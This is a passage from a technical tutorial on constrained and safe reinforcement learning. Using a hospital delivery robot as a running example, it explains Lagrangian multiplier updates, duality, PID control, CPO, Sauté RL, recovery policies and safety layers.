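From then on the pattern repeats every five rounds, with one round of crossing and four of going around. The average cost is 0.2 and the average return is 1.2, exactly the same as for the best feasible policy. But the robot never learns that policy, so an engineer who stops training gets a robot that either always crosses or always goes around.

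Adding up the updates shows how quickly the average approaches the limit. As long as λ never has to be cut off at zero, after K rounds

average cost − d = (λ_K − λ₀) / (ηK)

After 100 rounds, λ is 1.00 and the average cost is 0.30. After 1,000 rounds, the average cost is 0.21. The average falls only because the same excess is spread over more rounds. The total excess stays at about ten rounds' worth of crossings beyond the allowance, and later rounds never make up for it.

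If λ starts at 0, the robot first learns to do the task dangerously and then has to unlearn it. Geibel and Wysotzki's search instead started with an infinite λ and lowered it. If the cost is never negative and the limit d is zero, the update can't lower λ, because J_C − d is never below zero. One unlucky batch of episodes therefore raises λ for the rest of training.

### Zero duality gap

In the waiting area, the lowest value of D equalled the best feasible return. The difference between these two numbers is called the duality gap. It is zero in every finite CMDP with a feasible policy, but robots have continuous positions and speeds. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved that the gap is also zero for continuous states and actions if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy meets every limit with room to spare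 (Slater's condition). A limit of zero on a nonnegative cost fails this condition, since no policy can have a cost below zero.

The result isn't obvious, because the return is not a concave function of the policy, and non-concave problems can have a gap. The proof rules out a gap by showing that the best achievable return is a concave function of the limit. Given the best policies for two different limits, there is a policy that takes each action in each state as often, on average, as a mixture of the two would. Its return and cost therefore lie on the straight line between theirs, so the curve of best returns never falls below that line.

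In the waiting area, the curve is 1 + d for limits up to 1, so its slope is 1, the same as the correct λ. λ is a price in the sense that it measures how much return the robot would gain if the hospital allowed one more crossing per trip.

The mixture argument holds only for policies that can choose at random. Without random choice, the robot's best feasible option was to skirt the edge of the waiting area, for a return of 1.15. The lowest value of D is still 1.2, which leaves a gap of 0.05.

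The theorem covers all possible policies, and a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can match the action probabilities of any policy to within ε in every state, the gap is at most

(B₀ + ‖λ‖₁ · B) · ε / (1 − γ)

Here B₀ bounds the reward, B bounds the costs, and ‖λ‖₁ is the sum of the multipliers for a slightly stricter problem. If both bounds and the single multiplier are 1, ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the gap is at most 2, compared with a largest possible return of 100. They concede that most commonly used networks do not meet the condition for this bound, because they typically output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance.

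The method was tested on a grid with two bridges. The shorter route used an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99 per cent probability. When a shortest-path algorithm found the exact best policy for each λ, the gap almost vanished. With a single learning step for each λ, it shrank more slowly. In both cases the agent eventually used the safe bridge. Making the policy coarser, so that it treated groups of neighbouring cells alike, widened the gap, and the coarsest policy never learned the task.

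None of this guarantees that the final policy is safe. The theorem establishes that the lowest value of D equals the best feasible return, but the policy that training has reached at the correct λ may still be infeasible. Assuming that it must be feasible is Szepesvári's scalarization fallacy. The convergence proof also assumes that the learning algorithm comes within a fixed distance of the best policy at every λ, which nobody can check for a large network. Even a policy that solves the problem exactly satisfies only a limit on average cost.

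A designer who wants to limit the probability of danger can still use a multiplier by setting a stricter limit on the average. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) shows that, in a task without a fixed end, keeping the discounted sum of unsafe steps below γᵀ · δ is enough to stay safe up to step T with a probability of at least 1 − δ. With γ = 0.99, T = 500 and δ = 0.01, the limit is about 0.00007, roughly 150 times smaller than δ, and the guarantee ends at step 500.

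### A policy that responds late

The robot in the example switched policies as soon as λ passed 1. A real network takes many updates to change its behaviour, and λ keeps moving while it does. Suppose the robot's policy is always the best one for the value λ had ten rounds earlier. The robot then cuts through for the first 23 rounds, and λ climbs to 1.84 before the policy changes. After that, λ swings between about 0.8 and 1.8, and the robot repeatedly cuts through for 13 rounds and then goes round for 52. The average is still 13/65, or 0.2, but there are now long stretches in which every trip disturbs patients.

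*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) measured such a delay with an agent that had to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much as possible in a third region between them. The best policy chooses at random between the two moves available in each region. But for any given multipliers, training favours either moving back to the middle whenever possible or staying in one outer region for good, unless the multipliers make these options equally good. Each of these policies breaks at least one requirement, whereas in the waiting area example one of the two policies was feasible. In a run of 400,000 episodes, the multiplier for one region passed the value at which the favoured policy changes at around episode 382,000, but the agent didn't switch until around episode 390,000. It met the requirements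 only on average over many episodes.

Stooke and colleagues recognised the pattern from control engineering. The standard update makes λ proportional to the sum of all past excesses over the limit, which engineers call integral control. This kind of control tends to oscillate when the system responds slowly, because the accumulated sum is still large after the excess has disappeared.

The waiting area gives a compact version of the analysis, which goes back to Platt and Barr (1988). Let the robot adjust p gradually, in the direction that increases L, while λ follows the excess at a rate α:

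dp/dt = 1 − λ  and  dλ/dt = α(p − 0.2)

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

d²p/dt² = −α(p − 0.2)

This is the equation of a weight on a frictionless spring, so the crossing probability swings around 0.2 and never settles. In other problems, the curvature of the return and the cost return can damp the swings somewhat, but here both are linear in p.

### Slower prices and better controllers

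Tessler and colleagues dealt with the delay by updating λ much more slowly than the policy, which in turn learns more slowly than the critic. The step sizes shrink over time, and the ratio of λ's step size to the policy's goes to zero. They prove that training then converges to a policy that meets the cost limit, provided that every local minimum of the cost also meets it. This is a strong assumption for a neural network, and Calvo-Fullana and colleagues later argued that methods of this type do not in general reach the best policy.

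A multiplier that adjusts slowly also allows more violations early on, as Stooke and colleagues pointed out. In the waiting area, the total excess is about λ/η, so reducing the step size from 0.1 to 0.01 raises it from about 10 rounds' worth of crossings to about 100.

Tessler and colleagues tested their method on six simulated robots whose average motor torque had to stay below 25 per cent. They compared it with several fixed values of λ, and 0.1 was the most competitive.

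| Robot | Torque and reward, λ fixed at 0.1 | Torque and reward, λ adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 32.8%, 16.5 | 24.0%, 72.7 |
| Walker | 13.6%, 823.5 | 25.2%, 591.6 |
| Hopper | 15.7%, 865.9 | 26.0%, 1138.5 |
| Humanoid | 28.5%, 1151.8 | 24.3%, 606.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 13.9%, −0.4 | 26.7%, 1547.1 |
| Ant | 16.6%, 1012.2 | 15.2%, 1031.5 |

A single fixed λ left two robots over the limit and kept another from learning anything useful. Adjusting λ during training kept three of the six robots within the limit and left the other three slightly above it, though the walker did better on both measures with the fixed λ. A higher λ doesn't always reduce the cost. With λ fixed at 100, the humanoid used more torque than with no penalty, 30.5 per cent against 28.6, and earned much less reward. An algorithm that raises λ after every violation could make such a situation worse.

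Stooke and colleagues instead added two terms to the controller. With Δ = J_C − d for the current excess, I for the running sum of past excesses, never allowed below zero, and ∂ for the latest rise in cost, their rule is

λ = max(0, K_P · Δ + K_I · I + K_D · ∂)

The K's are weights that the engineer chooses. This update rule is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, a standard method for regulating machines. The proportional term responds immediately to the current excess over the limit. The derivative term raises the multiplier when the cost is rising, even if it is still below the limit, and is zero when the cost is falling so that it doesn't slow the fall. The integral term is necessary because the other two are zero once the cost is steady at its limit, and the multiplier must stay above zero there. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the standard update.

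In the spring equation, a proportional term of strength β adds friction:

d²p/dt² = −β · dp/dt − α(p − 0.2)

The swings now die out and p settles at 0.2, so the robot learns the best feasible policy. This only works if the policy changes gradually and can settle on any crossing probability, unlike the policy of the robot that jumped between extremes.

Stooke and colleagues tested their rule on Safety Gym robots ranging from a moving point to a four-legged robot with 12 joints. With the standard update, the cost oscillated or overshot its limit in most of the environments. A faster integral term removed the oscillations, but it made λ jump between extremes and lowered the return. Adding the proportional term damped the oscillations and kept the return high over a wide range of settings. In the four environments where they compared total violations during training, it also reduced violations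 for all but the fastest integral rates. The derivative term also kept the cost from overshooting. *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam, 2021) describes PID control as the last stage in a line of work that began with CPO and changed direction when tests in Safety Gym revealed CPO's limits.

*Saute RL* (2022), which introduced a competing method, found no significant difference between PID control and the standard update, even after considerable tuning. In its test with a simulated car, PID control had a lower mean cost during training than the standard update, 13.7 compared with 16.7, but its worst 1 per cent of episodes had costs above 83, compared with 64 for the standard update.

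The correct λ, like a fixed penalty, depends on the units of the reward. If the shortcut earns a reward of 3 instead of 2, λ has to rise twice as far, so the agent exceeds the limit for longer during training and the total excess doubles. Stooke and colleagues proposed rescaling the cost's influence on each policy update so that it equals the reward's when λ = 1. With this correction, learning looked nearly the same whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

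### The price as part of the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues accepted that the policy may keep switching, and built the switching into the deployed system. During training, their method draws λ at random and gives it to the policy as an extra input, so that the policy learns to act well for every value of λ. Once the robot is in use, the method updates λ after each period by the usual rule and gives the policy the current value.

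The guarantee then applies to what the robot does over time. If some policy keeps the average cost strictly below the limit, the costs are bounded and the measured costs are unbiased, then the long-run average cost meets the limit with probability 1. The average return is at most ηB²/2 below the best, where η is the step size and B is the largest possible gap between a single cost and the limit. In the waiting area, with η = 0.1 and B = 0.8, this bound is 0.032.

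With λ updated after every trip, the robot would settle into cutting through on one trip in five, in a fixed pattern rather than at random. This partly answers Szepesvári's complaint about random policies, since the hospital could look up why the robot cut through on a given trip. But their algorithm starts λ at zero when it is deployed, so a new robot would cut through on its first 13 trips. Those trips don't affect the long-run average, but patients would still notice them. Starting λ at 1 avoids most of the problem, if somebody knows that 1 is the right value.

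In their larger test, an agent had to divide its time among four regions, with minimum shares of 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent. All 100 runs met the requirements over 200,000 steps. The test showed that the method can satisfy several requirements at once. It did not measure how much return is lost in doing so, because the task had no separate reward to maximise.

An engineer could instead store every policy from training and pick one at random for each trip. In the waiting area, this comes close to the best feasible policy once the early rounds are a small enough share of the total. With neural networks, this method requires storing thousands of networks, because averaging their parameters does not average their behaviour.

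### Tuning and convergence in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still treat tuning as an open problem. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) argues that the standard update and PID control are both sensitive to their settings and need retuning for each environment. It uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), in which an estimator tracks how far the system departs from its expected behaviour and the controller compensates. The paper claims stable training without manual tuning, much as Stooke and colleagues had claimed greater robustness for PID control.

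*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how much tuning can remain when a method adjusts the penalty automatically. Its agent adapts to a new task from its own recent history, without further training of the network, and λ changes from episode to episode as it adapts. To set an upper bound on λ, the researchers first tried eight fixed penalties from 0.3 to 1,000 in each environment. They chose the largest value up to which the agent kept more than 75 per cent of its unpenalised return. The bound was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in two others, and it also served as the step size.

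In theory, a limit that applies in every state requires a separate multiplier for each state, but this seems to matter less in practice. *EigenSafe* (2025) used a single multiplier and found that it grew large enough during training to enforce the constraints.

*SGPC* gives two reasons for the oscillation. Once the policy meets the limit, λ falls, so the reward dominates and the policy exceeds the limit again. The reward critic may also be unreliable for safe behaviour, because it has learned mostly from unsafe behaviour. During training, *SGPC* searches for actions close to the policy's own choice with a lower predicted cost and pulls the policy towards them. The pull stops when the policy's choice is predicted to be safe, but its strength is retained, so it resumes at once if the policy drifts back towards unsafe actions. *SGPC* reports far fewer violations and smaller swings in cost at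 a similar or better return.

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies when the process has last-iterate convergence, meaning that the policy itself settles down and not just its average over training. For a fixed policy, L is linear in λ, so minimising it exactly would set λ to zero whenever the cost is below the limit and to its maximum whenever the cost is above. The paper adds a quadratic term so that the best λ changes continuously with the cost. It proves that even delayed updates converge for policies stored as a table of probabilities and trained with an entropy bonus, which is a small reward for choosing at random. The final policy may exceed the cost limit and fall short of the best return, but only by bounded amounts.

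The waiting area shows why the entropy bonus helps. With a bonus of weight τ, the best policy at each price is no longer all or nothing. The robot cuts through with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(1 − λ)/τ))

With τ = 0.1, this probability equals 0.2 when λ is about 1.14. Near that value, each update with a step size of 0.1 removes about 16 per cent of the remaining error, so λ settles, and the final policy cuts through on one trip in five. But training is no safer than before, because the robot still accumulates about eleven rounds' worth of crossings beyond its allowance while λ climbs from 0 to 1.14.

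## Changing the update, the reward or the policy's input

In the waiting-area example, the robot exceeded its allowance by about ten rounds' worth of crossings while the multiplier rose from zero to the right value. To avoid this, a designer can limit how far the policy may move in one update, change the reward as the predicted cost nears the limit, or add the remaining budget to the policy's input.

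### Constrained policy optimization

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted every policy during training to meet the limit at least approximately, and not just the final one. Their algorithm, CPO, therefore checks each change of policy against the limit before making it. This requires predicting the cost return of a policy that has never run. An exact formula exists:

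J_C(π′) = J_C(π) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

Here π is the current policy, π′ is the new one and A_C is the cost advantage under π. The average is over the states that π′ visits and the actions it takes there. Finding those states would require running π′ on the robot, so CPO uses the states that π visited instead. The resulting estimate, called a surrogate, needs only the trips already recorded. CPO estimates the new return in the same way.

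The surrogate is wrong when the new policy visits different states. Suppose the robot turns into a side corridor on one trip in ten and speeds on one in ten of those visits, and speeding has a cost of 1. Without discounting, its cost return is 0.01. A new policy that doubles both probabilities has a cost return of 0.04, but the surrogate predicts 0.03 because it counts the extra speeding only on the visits that the old policy made. With a limit of 0.03, the update would appear to meet the limit but actually exceed it by a third. If both probabilities rose only to 0.11, the error would be 0.0001.

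CPO therefore keeps each update small. It measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies choose actions with the same probabilities and grows as they differ. The policies whose average divergence from the current one is at most δ form the trust region. Each update solves

maximise E[A_R] subject to J_C(π) + E[A_C] / (1 − γ) ≤ d and KL ≤ δ

A neural network has too many parameters to solve this exactly. CPO replaces the two surrogates with linear approximations and the divergence with a quadratic one, a step that *TRC* (2023), a related method for limits on CVaR, also describes. If x is the change in the parameters, and g and b are the gradients of the reward and cost surrogates, the problem becomes

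maximise g·x subject to J_C(π) − d + b·x ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ

The matrix H describes how strongly each parameter change affects the action probabilities. CPO then shortens the step if it breaks a condition under the original surrogates.

In the waiting area, the robot makes one decision per trip, so its policy can't change which states it sees, and the surrogate is therefore exact. If the robot starts by cutting through on 10 per cent of trips and δ is 0.01, the next three updates raise the rate to about 14.5, 19.7 and then 20 per cent, and it stays there because 20 per cent is the limit.

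If the rate starts at 50 per cent, no policy in the trust region meets the limit. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores the reward and lowers the cost as far as the trust region allows. Four of these steps lower the rate to about 23 per cent, and the fifth update can reach 20 per cent. Until then, patients have more crossings than the limit allows, so CPO works as intended only if the first policy is within the limit.

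### How far an update can overshoot

Achiam and colleagues prove that, after an update of this kind,

J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C / (1 − γ)²

where ε_C is the size of the new policy's average cost advantage in the state where it is largest. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε_C = 0.1, the permitted excess is about 140. If no step costs more than 1, the discounted total can't exceed 100, so in this case the bound rules out nothing. Reducing the excess to 1 with the same ε_C would require a δ about 20,000 times smaller.

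The proof also assumes that CPO solves the update problem exactly, using exact averages. In practice, CPO relies on a limited batch of trips, learned critics and the linear approximations. The proof doesn't cover recovery steps, because it assumes that some policy in the trust region meets the surrogate limit.

Achiam and colleagues also derive a stricter update, which adds to the predicted cost a safety margin that grows with the divergence. If the first policy is feasible, this update keeps every later one feasible and never lowers the return. But when γ is near 1, the margin is so large that the steps may be tiny. Achiam and colleagues therefore use the trust region instead, which allows faster learning but doesn't guarantee feasibility.

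CPO's results in Safety Gym suggest that the loss matters. Zhang and Guo, whose own method is described later in this section, found that CPO went well over the cost limit in all six tasks they tried.

### Projections, barriers and switching

CPO handles reward and cost in one calculation, while projection-based constrained policy optimization (PCPO) separates them. PCPO first takes a step that improves the reward, then moves to the nearest policy that meets the approximate limit. It uses the same kind of local approximation as CPO, so the projected policy can still violate the actual limit.

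Barrier and penalty methods add a term for the cost to the training objective. Interior-point policy optimization (IPO) uses a logarithm of the remaining margin, d − J_C, which falls without bound as the margin approaches zero. This pushes the policy away from the limit before any violation occurs. The logarithm is undefined once the cost reaches the limit, so IPO needs a starting policy that satisfies the limit or some way to recover from one that doesn't. Penalized proximal policy optimization (P3O) subtracts a multiple of any cost above the limit, so its term is zero until the limit is exceeded. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) describes both penalties as beginning only after a violation, which is incorrect for IPO.

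Switching, which is simpler still, takes a step to raise the reward when the measured cost is within the limit and a step to lower the cost when it isn't. In the waiting area, the crossing rate would move back and forth around 20 per cent by about one step.

### A correction that depends on steepness

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) keeps the multiplier but strengthens it while the policy is over the limit. It starts from the shortest change in the parameters that would bring the policy back within the limit. If g is the predicted excess over the limit and ∇g its gradient, this change has length g/‖∇g‖. The policy therefore has to move further when the cost responds weakly to the parameters than when it responds strongly, in which case a long step would overshoot.

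Constraint-sensitive policy optimization (CSPO) turns this into an effective multiplier:

λ_eff = λ + α · max(g, 0) / ‖∇g‖²

The designer chooses α, between 0 and 1, as the fraction of the excess that the correction is meant to remove. The extra term responds to the current excess, like Stooke and colleagues' proportional term, but it adapts to the steepness and is zero below the limit.

Suppose the crossing probability p is the policy's only parameter, so that ∇g = 1, and let α = 1. With the same step size for λ as before and the best policy chosen in every round, the robot crosses on every trip for the first three rounds. Its excess over the limit then shrinks by a tenth per round, and the policy settles at one crossing in five trips. With the multiplier alone, the policy had switched between always crossing and never crossing.

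In this example, the correction removes the oscillation, but the robot still exceeds the limit by a total of ten rounds' worth of crossings, the same as without the correction. The correction is zero at the limit, so λ still has to rise to 1, and it rises only when the robot exceeds the limit.

Belouadah and colleagues prove that the correction preserves the first-order conditions for a solution, which hold wherever no small change would improve the policy within the limit. A neural network can meet these conditions without being the best policy. The proof requires smooth functions, and the convergence result also requires bounded gradients and a policy that is strictly within the limit. In navigation and locomotion tasks, they report that their method returns to safety faster than comparable methods and earns higher reward within the limit.

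### Scaling the reward by predicted cost

Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, leave the learning algorithm almost unchanged and multiply the reward by a weight. For each step, they add up the cost so far in the episode and the cost critic's prediction of the cost still to come. If the sum is C, the weight is

f = (1 − b^(C − d)) · b^d / (b^d − 1)

They set b = 3 and d = 25. The weight is 1 at zero cost and about 0.89 at a total cost of 23, so the agent keeps most of its reward. The weight then falls to 0 at 25, −2 at 26 and −8 at 27.

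A fixed penalty subtracts the same amount for the first unit of cost as for the twenty-sixth. The weight leaves the reward nearly unchanged until the cost nears the limit, then makes it negative. Doubling every reward also doubles the modulated reward, so the weight doesn't need retuning, whereas a penalty would.

However, the method needs positive rewards. The delivery robot gets −1 for every second on the way. Once its predicted total reaches 26, multiplying that reward by −2 gives it 2 points per second, so it can gain reward by waiting in the corridor after breaking the limit. A reward of zero stays zero under any weight, so a step that earns nothing is never penalized, however much cost it causes.

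The weight also depends on the cost so far, which the policy does not receive as an input. A robot with an accumulated cost of 2 and another with 24 must therefore follow the same policy at the same spot, even though their modulated rewards differ.

To let the agent explore, Zhang and Guo start with twice the real cost limit and lower it steadily over 50 training rounds (1.5 million of the 10 million steps). They cap the critic's predictions of future cost so that errors don't wipe out the reward. They also train the policy through the critic, so the agent learns directly which actions would lower its predicted cost.

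In six Safety Gym tasks, with three runs each, the average cost ended close to the limit of 25. The agent earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian in all six at a similar cost. Without the looser limit at the start, it earned much less in one of the two tasks where Zhang and Guo tested this. They do not prove that training will meet the limit, and the method relies on a critic that predicts future cost well.

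### An incentive below the limit

Hazra and colleagues wanted the agent to have some reason to reduce its cost before it reached the limit. Their method, IP3O, subtracts η times a function of the predicted excess x:

x if x ≥ 0, and α · (e^(x/α) − 1) if x < 0

Above the limit, the agent loses η points for each unit of cost, as with a fixed penalty. Below the limit, it still gains points by reducing the cost, but fewer and fewer as x falls. The total gain can't exceed ηα. This cap is meant to stop the agent from becoming so cautious that it neglects its task.

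Hazra and colleagues state a theorem that this objective has the same solutions as the original problem if η is at least as large as the correct multiplier. The waiting area, where the correct multiplier is 1, is a counterexample. With η = 2 and α = 0.1, the objective is highest when the robot cuts through on about 13 per cent of trips, for a return of 1.13, although the limit allows 20 per cent and a return of 1.2. The proof fails below the limit, where the incentive can be larger than the penalty the multiplier would give for the same cost. Hazra and colleagues also give a bound on the worst-case error, which fits the example better because it includes a term that grows with α and η.

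The policy gives up some return for a safety margin, which may be worth having when the predictions are unreliable. With a limit of 25 and α between 0.1 and 1, as in the paper's experiments, the margin would matter less than in the waiting area. The experiments covered three groups of simulated tasks. IP3O had the fewest violations in two groups and came close to the best method in the third, where α was 0.1 and the policy often exceeded the limit.

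In two running tasks, lowering the weight α from 0.5 to 0.1 increased both the reward and the frequency of violations. The designer therefore still has to tune α, and the stated limit alone doesn't determine the final cost.

### A budget the policy can see

A policy that can't see its past cost can't save its allowance for when it is most useful. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at the limit and changes with each step's cost:

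z₀ = d and z_{t+1} = (z_t − c_t) / γ

Dividing by γ keeps the budget in the units of the current step. The agent receives its ordinary reward while z is at least zero, and a large loss n at every step once z is negative. This turns a problem with a limit on every episode into an ordinary MDP, so almost any learning algorithm can train on it without a multiplier. Sootla and colleagues implement this change to the environment as a wrapper around existing simulators.

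Suppose a trip passes five waiting areas, and the hospital allows at most three crossings per trip. When the robot reaches an area, it sees whether cutting through would save 2, 6 or 12 seconds, with equal probability. Costs are undiscounted, and the robot maximises the time saved. Working backwards from the last area gives the smallest saving that justifies using one unit of the budget at each point.

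| Area | Budget on arrival | Smallest saving worth a crossing | Saving on this trip | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5.5 s | 6 s | cuts through |
| 2 | 2 | 6.4 s | 6 s | goes round |
| 3 | 2 | 4.9 s | 12 s | cuts through |
| 4 | 1 | 6.7 s | 6 s | goes round |
| 5 | 1 | 0 s | 2 s | cuts through |

The robot crosses the first area to save 6 seconds but goes round the second, where it would save the same time, because it now has less budget left to keep for a crossing that saves more. At the last area, an unused crossing has no further use, so the robot disturbs a roomful of patients to save 2 seconds. It would have gone round if it had no budget left.

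The best policy of this kind saves an average of 25.7 seconds per trip. To guarantee at most three crossings, a robot that couldn't see its budget would have to choose three areas beforehand and cut through only those, which would save 20 seconds.

The guarantee that no episode exceeds the budget holds only when the loss for overspending is infinite. Sootla and colleagues prove that the best achievable values approach those of the infinite problem as the finite loss n grows, provided that the rewards are bounded, the possible actions form a closed and bounded set, and the environment responds continuously. For any finite n, a small enough risk of overspending can still be worthwhile. If an action gains one point and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of bringing a total loss of 1,000, the expected loss is 0.1, so the agent will take the action.

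The formula checks the budget before each step, so in short episodes the program also has to check it at the end. Otherwise the agent never receives the loss for exceeding the budget on the final step. A neural network has to exceed the budget to learn about the loss, so none of this prevents harm during training.

### Changing the budget during training

*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), a second paper by Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, introduces Simmer, a method meant to make the learning phase safer by starting with a strict budget and relaxing it. They had noticed that smaller budgets led to smaller bursts of cost early in training. Simmer raises the budget towards its target when recent costs are low and lowers it when they are high. One version uses a controller like those used for the multiplier, while another learns by trial and error when to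 change the budget.

In a pendulum swing-up task, both versions reduced the number of episodes that exceeded the budget. In Safety Gym, combining a PID-controlled multiplier with a budget that rose from 10 to 25 in steps of 5 gave a return similar to that of PID control alone, with generally lower costs during training. The agent needed more training data because it was in effect learning a series of policies.

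Zhang and Guo do the opposite and start with a budget that is too large. A loose start helps the agent discover how to do its task and is harmless in a simulator, but a strict start makes more sense if the early mistakes happen in a real corridor. The strict start relies on the agent being able to do the task with the smallest budget. Sootla and colleagues concede that a strict start reduces the initial burst of violations without eliminating it, and that Simmer has no provable guarantee.

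They also found that adding the remaining budget to the policy's input helps when the limit is on the average cost. In their example, two safe paths through a hazard cross in the middle. Switching paths at the crossing breaks the limit, and a robot that observes only its position can't tell which path it took to get there. On the pendulum task, with the same default settings, PPO-Lagrangian had trouble converging without the budget as an input and almost never exceeded the average limit with it.

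### Choosing a budget after training

If training starts each episode with a randomly chosen budget, one policy can learn to handle every budget. The hospital could then allow three crossings by day and none at night without retraining. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* aims for the same flexibility using only recorded trips. It builds on the constrained decision transformer, a sequence model that predicts the next action from recent history and two targets, the reward still to be earned and the cost still allowed. During training, these targets are set to the reward and cost that followed in each recorded trip, and the operator chooses them when the policy is in use.

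Such a model imitates the recorded trips that match its targets. It treats the cost as a number to hit, although a limit is only a ceiling, and it may have few examples of the combination that the operator wants. The paper bounds the gap between the targets and the results by a quantity proportional to

(1/α + 2) · H²

where α is the probability that a recorded trip achieves the chosen reward and cost together, and H is the length of the episode. If half the trips match, the first factor is 4. If one in a thousand does, it is 1,002. Asking for a high reward and a low cost is therefore least reliable when the records contain few trips that achieved both.

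The proposed method, RCDT, adds a cost penalty with an automatically adjusted multiplier, gives more weight to recorded trajectories with a good balance of reward and cost, and uses a learned value estimate to favour actions with higher returns. The paper reports that a single trained policy outperforms earlier methods across several cost limits. The bound assumes the basic model, unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network, so it doesn't guarantee that RCDT will stay within a chosen budget.

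Good coverage doesn't remove the effect of luck, either. Suppose all the records come from the hurried delivery robot, which hits somebody on one trip in 100 and earns 80 points at zero cost on the other 99. If the operator asks the basic model for 80 points at zero cost, many records will match, and the model will largely copy the hurried driving, including its collision rate of about one in 100.

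## Using predicted cost to replace unsafe actions

Most of the methods described so far change what the delivery robot learns, and the robot then carries out whatever its policy proposes. A designer can also add a check that predicts the cost of each proposed action and replaces unsafe actions with safer ones before the robot moves. The check works both during exploration, when the policy is at its worst, and after training.

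### Steering exploration away from risk

This approach belongs to the second branch of García and Fernández's scheme, in which the agent still maximises the return but explores differently. Part of that branch, risk-directed exploration, uses a measure of risk to choose among actions. Neither of the survey's two examples uses a separate cost. Gehring and Precup (2013) measured the error in the agent's reward predictions after each action. Their agent picked the action with the highest Q + wC, where C converges to minus the average size of the error and w is its weight. Law (2005) combined the randomness of an action's outcomes with its expected return, and made the agent less likely to choose riskier actions.

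Measures like Gehring and Precup's can miss predictable harm. A robot that clips the same parked trolley on every trip soon learns to predict its rewards perfectly, so C approaches zero, its best possible value.

García and Fernández also objected that these methods only bias exploration and don't enforce a constraint, and that the agent can't recognise danger in its early steps because it has to learn the risk values as it goes. A separate cost with a firm threshold helps with reliable harm and enforcement, but it doesn't help the agent recognise danger in those early steps.

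### Handing over to a recovery policy

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, divide the work between two policies. A task policy maximises the reward and ignores the cost. A recovery policy chooses actions that lower the predicted risk. A cost critic, Q_risk, estimates the discounted probability that the run will end in a violation, and a threshold ε decides which policy acts:

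take the task action if Q_risk(s, a_task) ≤ ε, and the recovery action otherwise

Suppose the robot is driving at full speed three metres behind a patient, and the task policy proposes to keep going. If the critic estimates the risk at 0.08 and the threshold is 0.05, the recovery policy takes over and brakes.

The critic learns from the behaviour of the two policies together, so its predicted cost for maintaining speed accounts for the braking that would follow a moment later. A robot with a good recovery policy can therefore get closer to people before that policy takes over.

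When the recovery policy replaces an action proposed by the task policy, Thananjeyan and colleagues store the proposed action with the outcome of the replacement. The task policy then learns that proposing full speed near a patient results in slowing down. If the program recorded the braking action instead, the task policy would learn nothing about its own proposal and might keep repeating it. Even with this method, the task policy doesn't learn that full speed is dangerous, so the robot could move dangerously fast if an engineer later removed the recovery policy.

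They tested the method in six simulated tasks and on a surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images. They reported a ratio of task successes to violations that was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation and 3 times on the real robot, though a better ratio still allows violations.

Wang and colleagues train the critic and the recovery policy before the task begins. The robot first moves at random and receives only costs, and the critic learns from them. The recovery policy then learns to minimise the critic's predictions. Because this critic predicts the costs that follow if the robot keeps moving at random, it may overestimate the danger of an action followed by competent driving.

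They also found that the two policies can work against each other. If an obstacle stands between the robot and its goal, the task policy drives forward and the recovery policy drives back, so the robot moves back and forth at the edge of the recovery zone, even after training has settled. They addressed this by giving the task policy a bonus for proposing an action close to the recovery action when the risk is high, which greatly reduced violations in their navigation tests. But if the bonus is always positive, a robot could collect it by returning to dangerous places. Their theoretical result also covers only a single step.

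### The smallest change to an action

A recovery policy discards the proposed action entirely, although a small change might be enough. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) adds a safety layer, a short calculation that changes the action only as much as needed to keep the predicted next cost within a bound.

Suppose the robot's action a is its speed in metres per second, and its cost c measures closeness to the person ahead, from 0 when far away to 1 on contact. The hospital sets the bound C at 0.8. The method assumes that the next cost is roughly linear in the action:

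next cost ≈ c + g · a

The sensitivity g depends on the state, and a small neural network learns it from records of single steps. If the policy proposes the action a₀, the layer solves

minimise ½(a − a₀)² subject to c + g · a ≤ C

The Lagrangian for this problem is ½(a − a₀)² + λ(c + g · a − C). Setting its derivative with respect to a to zero gives

a = a₀ − λg

If the proposed action already meets the bound, λ is zero and the action stays the same. Otherwise the smallest sufficient change lands exactly on the bound, so c + g(a₀ − λg) = C, and therefore

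λ = max(0, (c + g · a₀ − C) / g²)

With a proposed speed of 2.0, a current cost of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 0.3, the predicted next cost is 0.5 + 0.3 × 2.0 = 1.1, which is 0.3 over the bound. Then λ = 0.3/0.09 ≈ 3.33, and the corrected speed is 2.0 − 3.33 × 0.3 = 1.0, which lowers the predicted cost to the bound of 0.8. The formula recalculates λ at every step, so training doesn't have to adjust λ. When an action has several components, the sensitivity g is a vector and its squared length replaces g².

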